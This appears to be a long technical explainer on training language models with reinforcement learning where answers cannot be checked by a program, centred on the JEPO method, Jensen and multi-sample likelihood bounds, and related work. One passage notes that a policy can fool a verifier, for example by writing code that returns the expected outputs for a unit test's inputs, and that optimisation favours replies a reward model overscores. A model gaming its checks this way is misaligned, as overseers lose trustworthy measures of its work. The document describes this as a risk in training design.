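# Reinforcement learning for language models on long-form text that no program can check

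## Why reinforcement learning for language models has depended on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system produces an output, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For language models, it usually comes last. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then trains it to reproduce example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the good ones.

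This last stage has improved language models most in mathematics with short answers and in programming. In both, a program can supply the reward by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against tests. No comparable program exists for a proof in ordinary prose, an explanation of a medical finding or a legal memorandum. Much of what people want from language models is text of this sort, and there is plenty of it to train on. Most methods that researchers have proposed for such text modify the procedure for checkable answers, so it helps to understand that procedure first.

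### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution: for a prompt x, it gives a probability to every text y that it might write in reply. On reasoning tasks the reply has two parts. The model first writes a chain of thought c, which is its working, and then an answer a. The dataset supplies a reference answer a* for each prompt, which may be a single number or a whole proof. Since the model writes from left to right, the probability of a reply is a product:

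π(y | x) = π(c | x) · π(a | x, c)

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier, an automatic procedure that decides whether the answer is correct. In mathematics the verifier is typically a program that tests whether the model's answer a and the reference answer a* are the same expression. In programming it is a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs whose correct outputs are known. The reward r is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

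The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible, and for that one has to know how the average responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The policy gradient gives the answer:

∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E is an average over replies sampled from the policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes reply y more probable. The identity follows in one line from ∇π = π · ∇ log π. The gradient depends on the verifier only through its score, so training doesn't require differentiating through a symbolic matcher or a code interpreter. Sampling some replies, scoring them, and weighting each reply's direction by its score is enough to estimate the gradient.

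With only a few samples per prompt this estimate is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced JEPO, an algorithm for training on answers that no program can check, and compared it with a standard RLVR procedure that uses a leave-one-out baseline. For reply i, the baseline is the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, Aᵢ, and the update for n replies moves the parameters along

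(1/n) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

One of their prompts is to find the value of c for which the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 has radius 1. Completing the square gives (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² = 34 − c, so the reference answer is 33. Suppose the model writes four replies, ending in 33, 35, 34 and 33.

| Reply | Answer | Reward | Average reward of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
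| 2 | 35 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 33 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

The step makes replies 1 and 4 more probable and replies 2 and 3 less probable. Without the baseline, the two wrong replies would have had weight zero, so the estimate would not have pushed directly against them. The baseline does not bias the estimate, because it does not depend on the reply whose reward it is subtracted from and the average of ∇ log π is zero (the probabilities sum to one). Tang and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards and clip the result to between −1 and 1, which turns every ±2/3 in this example into ±1.

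If all four replies earn the same reward, whether because the prompt was too easy or too hard, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because log π(y | x) is the sum of log π(c | x) and log π(a | x, c), the same advantage multiplies both terms. The update therefore changes the reasoning as well as the answer, even though the verifier checks only the answer. A chain of thought that reaches 33 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same advantage of +2/3 as a sound one.

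Many such steps in a row can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so the objective usually includes a penalty on distance. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The average is again over replies from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under the reference model. Training then maximises E[r] − β · KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In their main experiments on short-answer mathematics, Tang and colleagues set β to 0.001. At that value, a reply that is four times as probable under the policy as under the reference model receives a penalty of about 0.001 × log 4, or 0.0014, compared with a possible reward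 of 1. The penalty is small, but they found it useful for keeping the format of the replies intact and for limiting drift when updates are noisy.

### What a verifier offers and what it costs

The older way to get a reward, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's judgements. Annotators compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the move to verifiers as a change in the statistical problem. The hard part of using human feedback is estimating a reply's hidden quality from noisy judgements by people who disagree. A verifier gives a nearly deterministic reward, and the hard part becomes finding replies that earn it, which may be rare.

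A learned score is risky to maximise. A reward model can be accurate on average and still score some replies far too high, and optimisation tends to favour those replies. The policy may then produce replies of a kind that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data. A common result is repetitive, overly long answers that people dislike. A symbolic matcher gives a wrong answer to the circle problem a 0 however fluent the working is, and its standard stays the same as the policy changes. It also takes almost no compute per answer. A verifier can still be fooled. For example, code can pass a unit test by returning the expected output for the test's inputs. But a verifier has fewer weaknesses than a reward model, and they are easier to inspect.

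Checkable rewards only work for tasks where the answer is short enough to compare with a reference or is code that can be run. Even for these tasks, as Liu and colleagues point out, the reward captures a narrow idea of quality that leaves out clarity and tone.

Even checkable answers can be graded incorrectly. The simplest checker compares two strings of characters, so it rejects correct answers written in a different notation. Mathematical RLVR therefore generally uses more lenient tools, such as SymPy, a computer-algebra library that can test whether two short expressions are equivalent. Leniency can also cause errors. Tang and colleagues give the example of a checker that might accept 3.1415926 for π, although the two numbers are not equal. For most numerical answers, the compromise works.

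Automatic checking works less well for an item that Tang and colleagues take from Numina, a large collection of mathematics problems with solutions. The reference answer is the statement "for all real x, x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0". A model might instead write that no real x makes x² + (a − 1)x + 1 negative, or it might write −1 ≤ a ≤ 3. The interval is the same condition on a, since the quadratic is never negative exactly when (a − 1)² ≤ 4. A teacher would accept the interval if the problem asked for the possible values of a, but would want the full statement if it asked for the negation of a proposition. To mark this answer correctly, a program must parse a quantifier and an inequality, test whether the response is equivalent to the reference, and take account of what the problem asked. Parsing rules written for particular cases can handle some of this, but according to Tang and colleagues they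 often reject correct answers.

Such a rejection, a false negative, does more damage than a missing data point. If the second reply in the earlier example, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, was in fact correct but in an unexpected form, the rewards should have been 1, 1, 0, 1 and its advantage +1/3. The matcher instead gives it an advantage of −2/3, and the step makes a correct piece of reasoning less likely. If the matcher cannot parse the reference answer at all, every reply scores 0, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Tang and colleagues estimated that the automatic scorer could not verify at least 40% of the about 22,000 examples in the Numina set they prepared.

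They therefore define data as unverifiable if the reference answer "cannot be verified with a reasonably simple automatic procedure". They concede that the boundary is blurry in practice, and "reasonably" is open to interpretation. The definition also depends on the available tools, because a better parser would make some of these answers verifiable. Length is only a rough guide to whether an answer can be verified, since the Numina inequality fits on one line.

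Tang and colleagues sort their datasets into three classes on this basis. MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems whose answers are mostly integers and short expressions, is verifiable. The Numina set is semi-verifiable because SymPy can process some of its answers but not others. Their unverifiable set, Numina-proof, consists of 58,088 proofs, often several paragraphs long, with no short final answer to extract.

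### Formal proofs and prose proofs

A proof is harder to check than a numerical answer. A theorem usually has many correct proofs, so a model's proof can differ from the reference in every sentence and still be right. Comparing the two is therefore of little use, and the grader has to check the argument itself. Whether a program can do this depends on whether the proof is written in a formal language or in ordinary prose.

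In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A program can check that each step does, so RLVR applies to Lean proofs as it does to code. Proofs written in prose leave out most of this detail. A mathematician writes "by symmetry" or "a similar argument shows", omits routine calculations, and relies on the reader to choose the intended meaning of a phrase. Anyone checking such a proof has to fill the gaps, and deciding whether a gap is harmless takes mathematical reasoning that can't be reduced to a fixed set of rules.

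Language models have become good at translating prose into Lean, which a program can check, but a successful check confirms only what the Lean code states. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the Lean results often assume stronger bounds on derivatives than the paper does. Stronger assumptions make a theorem weaker, so for at least one lemma Lean verified a weaker statement than the one in the paper. This may not matter for the main result. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a comparison of the code with the paper, thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does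 not add up*. The mismatch is still a problem for training, because a reward from Lean applies only to the formal text, and whether that text matches the prose has to be judged separately.

Models' ability to write and assess prose proofs has changed quickly. In 2025, Tang and colleagues declined to grade their models' proofs, saying that long answers were hard to assess even for the best models. They cited *Proof or Bluff?*, in which Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) evaluated language models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. That paper is now out of date as a description of what models can write. Later in 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in natural language. Three former winners of the competition graded the proofs and gave them 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s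 math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The same article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why training on such proofs had looked impractical: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI's team evidently found a way to train on them. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes their approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof tools. The company did not disclose where the reward came from.

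Since then the problems have moved from competitions to research, and checking the answers now takes longer than producing them. In February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

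The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the part that Lean has not checked. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small number, but it reflects only the errors found when people had barely begun reading the manuscripts.

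Language models' ability to write long proofs has advanced well beyond our ability to grade them reliably at low cost. In its own releases, OpenAI relies on Lean and outside mathematicians to verify results, but neither fits easily into a training loop for prose. Tang and colleagues used 64 or 128 prompts per update, depending on the size of the model, with four replies to each, so they had to score 256 or 512 replies before each update. A single pass over the training proofs in Numina-proof would require more than 200,000 gradings. Experts can review a few important papers, but they cannot grade proofs at this scale.

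### What can take the verifier's place

The training step itself needs only a number for each reply, and researchers have looked for that number in three places.

One is the reference answer a*, which can be used to measure how probable the policy makes a* after its own chain of thought, π(a* | x, c), or the logarithm of that probability. A chain of thought that completes the square correctly should make "33" very likely to come next, and one with a slip should make it less likely. This likelihood reward requires no matching, and one can compute it for a whole proof as easily as for an integer. However, it still requires a reference answer, and it favours the particular wording of that answer over other correct ones.

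Another is a learned judge, a second model (usually a language model) that scores the reply, sometimes against a written list of criteria. A judge can give credit to a correct proof that looks nothing like the reference, but it has the same weakness as other learned rewards. Tang and colleagues doubted that judges were reliable enough on long or specialised text, and used one only to evaluate short answers, never to train.

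The remaining source is the policy's own confidence, measured for instance by how much probability it puts on its answer or how often several of its replies agree. This takes the fewest resources of the substitutes because it needs neither a reference answer nor a second model, but nothing outside the model checks whether the rewarded answer is true. If three of the four replies to the circle problem had ended in 35, a reward for agreement would have trained the model towards 35.

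## Treating the chain of thought as a hidden variable

A likelihood reward scores one chain of thought at a time, by the probability of the reference answer after it. The objective behind JEPO starts from something broader: the probability that the policy reaches the reference answer by any chain at all. A training set of proofs contains the problem x and the finished proof a*, but not the thinking that led from one to the other. Statisticians call such an unrecorded quantity a hidden (or latent) variable, and they deal with it by summing over every value it could have taken:

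π(a* | x) = Σ_c π(c | x) · π(a* | x, c) = E[ π(a* | x, c) ]

The sum is over all possible chains, and E is the average over chains the policy generates for this prompt. The result is called the marginal likelihood, or the evidence. Tang and colleagues aim to increase its logarithm.

Here π(a* | x) means the marginal likelihood of a*, which sums over possible chains of thought, rather than the probability that the model gives a* without thinking first. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate symbol for the marginal likelihood to avoid confusion. The difference between the two can be large. *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured it for three language models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found that the correct answer was much more probable after a chain of thought than without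 one. One of the problems asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half that much white. A chain that works out 2/2 = 1 and then 2 + 1 = 3 makes the answer "3" more likely than a chain that adds 2 and 2.

Chen and colleagues also point out that majority voting approximates choosing the answer with the highest marginal likelihood. As a model writes more chains, each followed by an answer, the share of replies that end in a particular answer approaches that answer's marginal likelihood.

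There is a close link to RLVR as well. Suppose the verifier accepts only the exact string a*. The average reward is then the probability of producing a*, which is π(a* | x), so for a single prompt RLVR and maximum likelihood have the same best policy. They part ways when one model has to learn from many prompts. Write p for π(a* | x). The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100 and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relation precise with a series:

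log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, and the later terms matter most when successes are rare.

Sampling is useless for long answers because it almost never reproduces the reference word for word. If the policy gives the tokens of a 300-token proof an average probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. We can still compute π(a* | x, c) for any chain c the model has written, by running the reference proof a* through the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but we can't compute the sum over all chains.

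### Why samples do not give the gradient

Sampling a few chains looks like the obvious substitute for the full sum. It works for the marginal likelihood itself, since the mean of π(a* | x, c) over a handful of chains is right on average. It does not work for the gradient of the logarithm:

∇ log π(a* | x) = ∇π(a* | x) / π(a* | x)

Samples give unbiased estimates of the numerator and denominator, but dividing one estimate by the other does not give an unbiased estimate of the ratio.

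Estimating the factor 1/π(a* | x) from a single sampled chain can make it far too large on average. Suppose the policy has only two chains for some prompt and writes each half the time. The reference answer has probability 0.4 after the good chain and 0.001 after the bad one. The marginal likelihood is the mean of these, 0.2005, so the correct factor is about 5. The single-chain estimate is 2.5 after the good chain and 1,000 after the bad one, which averages to about 501, or about 100 times the correct value.

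Tang and colleagues write that the gradient cannot be estimated from samples without bias. This is true for a fixed number of samples, but not in general. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with a pass-or-fail reward, the gradient of log p equals the average of ∇ log π over successful replies only. One could therefore get an unbiased estimate by sampling until a reply succeeds and using that reply. This takes 1/p samples on average, which might be a few for the circle problem of the previous section but is 10⁹⁰ for a 300-token proof.

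The paper samples a fixed number N of replies and averages over those that succeed. This gives an unbiased estimate of the series above cut off after N terms, so extra samples bring the objective itself closer to the log-likelihood. The method still needs at least one success, and sampled replies do not match a long proof word for word.

### Jensen's lower bound

Tang and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with a quantity that is never larger and that samples can estimate. The logarithm is a concave function: its graph bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and applied to the marginal likelihood it reads

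log π(a* | x) = log E[ π(a* | x, c) ] ≥ E[ log π(a* | x, c) ]

The right-hand side is Jensen's lower bound. The average is now outside the logarithm, so the log-probability of the reference answer after a single sampled chain is an unbiased estimate of the bound. The gradient of the bound also has an unbiased estimate, which combines a policy gradient for the chain with a supervised term for the answer. *RLP* (2025) uses the same inequality in pre-training, where the model writes a short thought before it predicts the next token of ordinary text.

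In the two-chain example, the true log-likelihood is log 0.2005 = −1.61. The bound is the average of log 0.4 = −0.92 and log 0.001 = −6.91, which is −3.91, about 2.3 lower. The bound replaces the ordinary mean of 0.4 and 0.001 with their geometric mean, √(0.4 × 0.001) = 0.02, which is about a tenth of the true likelihood.

The gap has an exact meaning. By Bayes' rule, someone who knew the prompt and the reference answer and had to guess which chain came between them would give chain c the probability

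p(c | x, a*) = π(c | x) · π(a* | x, c) / π(a* | x)

This is the posterior over chains. It starts from the policy's own habits and reweights each chain by how well it predicts the answer. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log π(a* | x, c) = log π(a* | x) − log( π(c | x) / p(c | x, a*) )

Now average both sides over chains from the policy. The left side becomes Jensen's bound, and the last term on the right becomes a KL divergence:

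log π(a* | x) − E[ log π(a* | x, c) ] = KL( π(· | x), p(· | x, a*) )

So the bound gets looser as the chains the policy writes differ more from the chains that would explain the answer. In the example, the posterior gives the good chain a probability of 0.4/0.401, or 99.75%, and the bad chain 0.25%, while the policy gives each 50%. The divergence between these two distributions is again about 2.3.

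The gap is zero exactly when every chain that the policy can write gives the reference answer the same probability. The posterior then equals the policy, because knowing the answer gives no information about the chain. A policy meets this condition if it writes only equally good chains, or if its answers do not depend on its chain of thought. The bound is therefore tight in the second case even though the reasoning is not used. Tang and colleagues do not expect the condition to hold in practice.

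The looseness of the Jensen bound matters because the bound and the log-likelihood can rank policies differently. Suppose that after every chain from a second policy, the reference answer has probability 0.05, so that its log-likelihood and its bound are both −3.00. The policy above produces the reference answer four times as often and has a higher log-likelihood, at −1.61, but its bound is lower, at −3.91. The logarithm falls so steeply near zero that one very bad chain lowers the bound more than a good chain raises it. Training on the single-sample bound therefore favours a policy that avoids very bad chains over one that is right more often, which is a questionable preference for hard problems, where most attempts fail.

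### Averaging over several chains

One remedy is to average over several chains before taking the logarithm. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced this idea for neural networks that model images through hidden variables, and Tang and colleagues adapted it to chains of thought. With n chains c₁, …, cₙ that the policy writes independently, the multi-sample bound is

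L⁽ⁿ⁾ = E[ log( (1/n) · Σᵢ π(a* | x, cᵢ) ) ]

For n = 1 this is Jensen's bound. For n = 2 in the example, both chains are good a quarter of the time (log 0.4 = −0.92), one is good and one is bad half the time (log 0.2005 = −1.61), and both are bad a quarter of the time (log 0.001 = −6.91). The weighted average is −2.76. This already ranks the two policies above correctly, since the dull policy stays at −3.00 for any n. Continuing the calculation gives the following values.

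| Chains n | Bound | Chance that every chain is the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.91 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −2.76 | 1/4 |
| 4 | −1.97 | 1/16 |
| 8 | −1.70 | 1/256 |
| no limit | −1.61 | 0 |

The last column explains most of the improvement. A bad chain lowers the bound sharply when it is the only sample inside the logarithm, but only slightly when it is averaged with a good one. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) gives a similar explanation for the general case. The mean over n samples is unbiased for every n, but it falls near zero less often as n grows, and values near zero make the bound loose.

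Burda and colleagues proved that adding a sample never loosens the bound. For two chains, Jensen's inequality says that the log of the mean of two probabilities is at least the mean of their logs, and averaging over all pairs of chains gives L⁽²⁾ ≥ L⁽¹⁾. For more chains, they write the mean of the larger set as the average of the means of its smaller subsets and apply the same inequality. They also showed that the bound approaches the true log-likelihood as n grows, provided the quantities in the mean are bounded. That condition holds here because the quantities are probabilities, which never exceed 1.

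Using the same n samples on the single-sample bound means averaging n logarithms, which makes the estimate less noisy but leaves its expected value at −3.91. Burda and colleagues compared the two uses of extra samples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With one layer of hidden variables and one sample, their model had a test negative log-likelihood of 86.76 (lower is better). With fifty samples, it fell to 86.35 when they averaged the logarithms and to 84.78 when they took the logarithm of the average.

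It is less clear how much a few chains help with long answers, because small differences per token add up. If one chain raises the log-probability of a 500-token proof by just 0.05 per token relative to another, the totals differ by 25, and the proof is about 70 billion times as probable after the better chain. The best chain in the sample then contributes almost all of the mean. With n chains, the log of the mean is never above the proof's log-probability after the best chain, and at most log n below it. For four chains that gap is at most 1.39, so on a long proof the multi-sample bound is close to a score for the best of four attempts. The bound can still be far below the true log-likelihood if the policy seldom writes the chains that would make the proof likely.

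### Drawing chains from a second distribution

The gap can also be closed from the other side, by sampling better chains. Let q(c | x, a*) be any distribution over chains, including one that has seen the reference answer. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the marginal likelihood and then applying Jensen's inequality gives the full evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log π(a* | x) ≥ E_q[ log π(a* | x, c) ] − KL( q(· | x, a*), π(· | x) )

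E_q is the average over chains from q. The first term is large when q's chains predict the answer well. The second term penalizes q for chains that the policy would not write. Otherwise, q could copy the answer into the chain without penalty. The remaining gap is KL(q, p(· | x, a*)), which is zero only if q equals the posterior.

Suppose that in the two-chain example q always writes the good chain. The first term of the bound is then log 0.4 = −0.92. The policy writes that chain only half the time, so the penalty is log 2 = 0.69, and the bound comes to −1.609. With one chain from q, the bound is closer to the true value of −1.607 than it is with eight chains from the policy.

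Setting q equal to the policy makes the KL term zero and leaves Jensen's bound. Tang and colleagues prove that the gradients are also equal. Jensen's bound is thus the ELBO without a separate inference distribution. In older work on hidden-variable models, this would have been a poor choice because the distribution of the hidden variable was often fixed in advance. Burda and colleagues fixed it as a standard Gaussian, so random draws from it didn't depend on the particular image. A language model's chains are already informed guesses, and training can improve them. JEPO moves the policy towards chains that predict the answer, rather than fitting q to the posterior.

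Tang and colleagues made this choice to avoid training a second large language model, which a good q for reasoning would have to be. Zhou and colleagues do train one, and it receives the answer as a hint. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that when a question is too hard for the model, chains written from the prompt alone may all fail to predict the answer, so most of the sampling is wasted. Averaging over more chains from the policy does not solve this problem if none of them is good.

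The two remedies are related. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017) showed in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* that the multi-sample bound can be read as an ordinary ELBO with a more complex q. The bound of Burda and colleagues, in its original form, combines the two remedies by drawing its n samples from q and correcting each one for the difference between q and the model's own distribution.

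In that combined setting, tightening the bound has a drawback. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) studies models with a generative network, which models the data, and an inference network, which supplies q. It measures the signal-to-noise ratio of each network's gradient estimate, meaning the size of the estimate's average divided by its standard deviation. As the number of samples n inside the logarithm increases, this ratio eventually grows in proportion to √n for the generative network but shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for the inference network. This happens because a mean over many samples is accurate whatever q they came from, so q has less and less influence on the bound. The inference network's true gradient therefore falls as 1/n, while the noise in its estimate falls only as 1/√n. In a test on a simple Gaussian model,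 gradient estimates for the inference network at large n were about as likely to be positive as negative, which makes them nearly useless for training.

This theorem does not apply directly to JEPO. It assumes that one can differentiate through the sampled variable, which is possible for a continuous quantity but not for a sequence of words. More importantly, the policy's chain probabilities π(c | x) serve as the proposal distribution but are also part of the likelihood, so as n grows their gradient tends to the gradient of log π(a* | x) and not to zero. Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite Rainforth and colleagues for a similar problem. The part of JEPO's gradient that updates the chains tends to become noisier as n increases, because the same number, the log of the mean, multiplies every chain's update whether or not that chain helped. Tang and colleagues subtract a leave-one-out baseline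 to reduce this noise.

### What the KL penalty adds

JEPO keeps the usual KL penalty towards the frozen reference model π_ref. Tang and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, subtracting this penalty from a lower bound on a likelihood gives another ELBO, for a slightly different model, though they acknowledge that the subtraction seems ad hoc.

Imagine that the frozen reference model writes the chain and the trained policy writes only the answer. The marginal likelihood of this hybrid is

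p_hybrid(a* | x) = Σ_c π_ref(c | x) · π(a* | x, c)

Now write down its ELBO and let the policy's own chain distribution play the part of q:

log p_hybrid(a* | x) ≥ E[ log π(a* | x, c) ] − KL_c( π, π_ref )

The average is over chains sampled from the policy, and KL_c is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the chain alone. The right-hand side is Jensen's bound minus a KL penalty with weight 1. Under this reading, the policy's chains are guesses about which of the reference model's chains would have led to the answer.

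If the reference model in the two-chain example writes each chain half the time, and training makes the policy always write the good one, Jensen's bound rises from −3.91 to −0.92. The penalty is log 2, so the regularised objective rises only to −1.61, its maximum while the answer probabilities stay the same. This objective rewards the policy for finding the good chain but not for writing it more often than the reference model would.

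Chen and colleagues had already derived JEPO's regularised single-sample objective in 2024. They started with the frozen model as the source of chains, introduced a separate "reasoner" q, and then used the policy as the reasoner to avoid training another model.

In practice the penalty has only a thousandth of the weight that the result requires, and Tang and colleagues apply it to the whole reply, answer included. With a weight β on the chain penalty and fixed answer probabilities, the best policy writes chain c with probability proportional to

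π_ref(c | x) · π(a* | x, c)^(1/β)

At β = 1 the best policy is the hybrid model's posterior. If two chains are equally likely under the reference model, and the answer has probability 0.40 after one and 0.39 after the other, their shares are 50.6% and 49.4%. At β = 0.001 the exponent is 1,000, and the best policy produces the slightly better chain about a hundred billion times as often as the other. The objective is also no longer a lower bound on the hybrid's log-likelihood. In the earlier two-chain example, a policy that always writes the good chain scores −0.92 at this weight, well above the hybrid's −1.61, although still below the policy's own log-likelihood.

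## The JEPO update, step by step

To raise Jensen's bound, JEPO needs an estimate of the bound's gradient, and a few chains of thought per prompt are enough to compute one. Tang, Wang and Munos (2025), in *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound*, the preprint of the JEPO paper, describe the procedure. For a prompt x with reference answer a*, one update goes like this:

1. The policy writes n replies to x. Tang and colleagues used n = 4.
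2. The training program cuts each reply where the answer begins. It keeps the chain of thought cᵢ and discards the answer that the model wrote.
3. It puts the reference answer a* after each chain.
4. It runs the model over each combined text and reads off the log-probability of a*.
5. It compares the n log-probabilities and gives each chain an advantage.
6. It changes the parameters so that chains with a positive advantage become more probable, and so that a* becomes more probable after the chains.

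### Scoring a proof that the model did not write

A language model can score an existing text much faster than it can write a new one. To write, it has to produce one token, add it to its input and go on to the next. When the text is already there, a single forward pass gives the model's prediction at every position at once. The log-probability of the reference answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(a* | x, c) = Σₜ log π(a*ₜ | x, c, a*₁, …, a*ₜ₋₁)

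The model predicts each token of the reference answer from the prompt, the chain and the reference tokens before it. If the model gives the opening sentence a low probability, this lowers the total log-probability only once, because the predictions for the next sentence still start from the reference text.

The answer the model wrote doesn't affect this score, so the model doesn't need to sample one, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. On proofs, skipping the answer could save a good part of the compute used for generation, since the answer may be longer than the chain.

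The chains must be sampled from the policy's distribution, because the bound is an average over that distribution. Tang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded no tokens, however unlikely. Other settings made training unstable in their early trials.

The chain and the answer must also be joined carefully, because a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may merge the last character of one with the first character of the other. If the program cuts the text where such a merge would normally occur, the resulting token sequence is rare in ordinary text, and the model may give it a misleadingly low probability. Tang and colleagues asked the model to introduce its answer with the phrase "the final answer is". Kwiatkowski and colleagues had their models put the answer between tags instead, and the program cut each chain just before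 the closing bracket of the opening tag. No token in the vocabularies of their Llama and Qwen models contains both that bracket and the letter before it, so a token always ends there. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took the idea from VeriFree, a method whose reward is the probability of the reference answer rather than its logarithm.

### A term for the chain and a term for the answer

The single-sample bound is the sum over chains of π(c | x) · log π(a* | x, c). Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so the product rule gives two sums:

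∇L = Σ_c ∇π(c | x) · log π(a* | x, c) + Σ_c π(c | x) · ∇ log π(a* | x, c)

Replacing ∇π with π · ∇ log π in the first sum turns both into averages over chains from the policy:

∇L = E[ log π(a* | x, c) · ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(a* | x, c) ]

The first term is a policy gradient that trains the chain of thought, with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. The second is a supervised term that trains the model to write the reference answer after the chain. In JEPO the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so the model can raise it either by writing better chains or by getting better at writing the reference answer after the chains it already writes. RLVR has no supervised term because its reward comes from an outside program and does not change with the parameters.

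Without a chain of thought, the policy-gradient term disappears and the update becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning from prompt to answer. JEPO's supervised term differs in that the chains change as the policy changes, so the same proof follows different text each time it comes up in training.

Programmers do not usually code these gradients by hand. They write down a quantity and let software differentiate it, and the obvious quantity, the average log-probability over the sampled chains, gives only the supervised term. Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that the full gradient comes from differentiating

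(R − b)_fixed · log π(c | x) + R

where R is the reward, here log π(a* | x, c), b is a baseline that does not depend on c, and the subscript tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant.

With n chains per prompt, write ℓᵢ for log π(a* | x, cᵢ), and let the baseline vᵢ be the average of the other n − 1 log-probabilities. The estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ (ℓᵢ − vᵢ) · ∇ log π(cᵢ | x) + ∇ℓᵢ ]

As in RLVR, the leave-one-out baseline introduces no bias, and it affects only the policy-gradient term. The supervised term gives all n chains the same weight, regardless of how well they predict the answer.

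### Scoring the group as a whole

The multi-sample bound gives the whole group one score, the logarithm of the average probability:

M = log( (1/n) · Σⱼ π(a* | x, cⱼ) ) = log( (1/n) · Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) )

The same product rule, applied to an average over n chains at once, gives

∇L⁽ⁿ⁾ = E[ Σᵢ (M − ṽᵢ) · ∇ log π(cᵢ | x) + Σᵢ wᵢ · ∇ℓᵢ ]

Here ṽᵢ is the same log-mean-exp computed over the other n − 1 chains, and wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ) is chain i's share of the total probability. With ṽᵢ subtracted, the multiplier is the amount by which chain i changes the group's score.

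A computer can't evaluate M for a long proof directly. A log-probability of −330 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴³, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The standard solution is to take out the largest log-probability, ℓ_max, first:

M = ℓ_max + log( (1/n) · Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − ℓ_max) )

The largest exponential is now exactly 1, and any that still round to zero are too small to matter.

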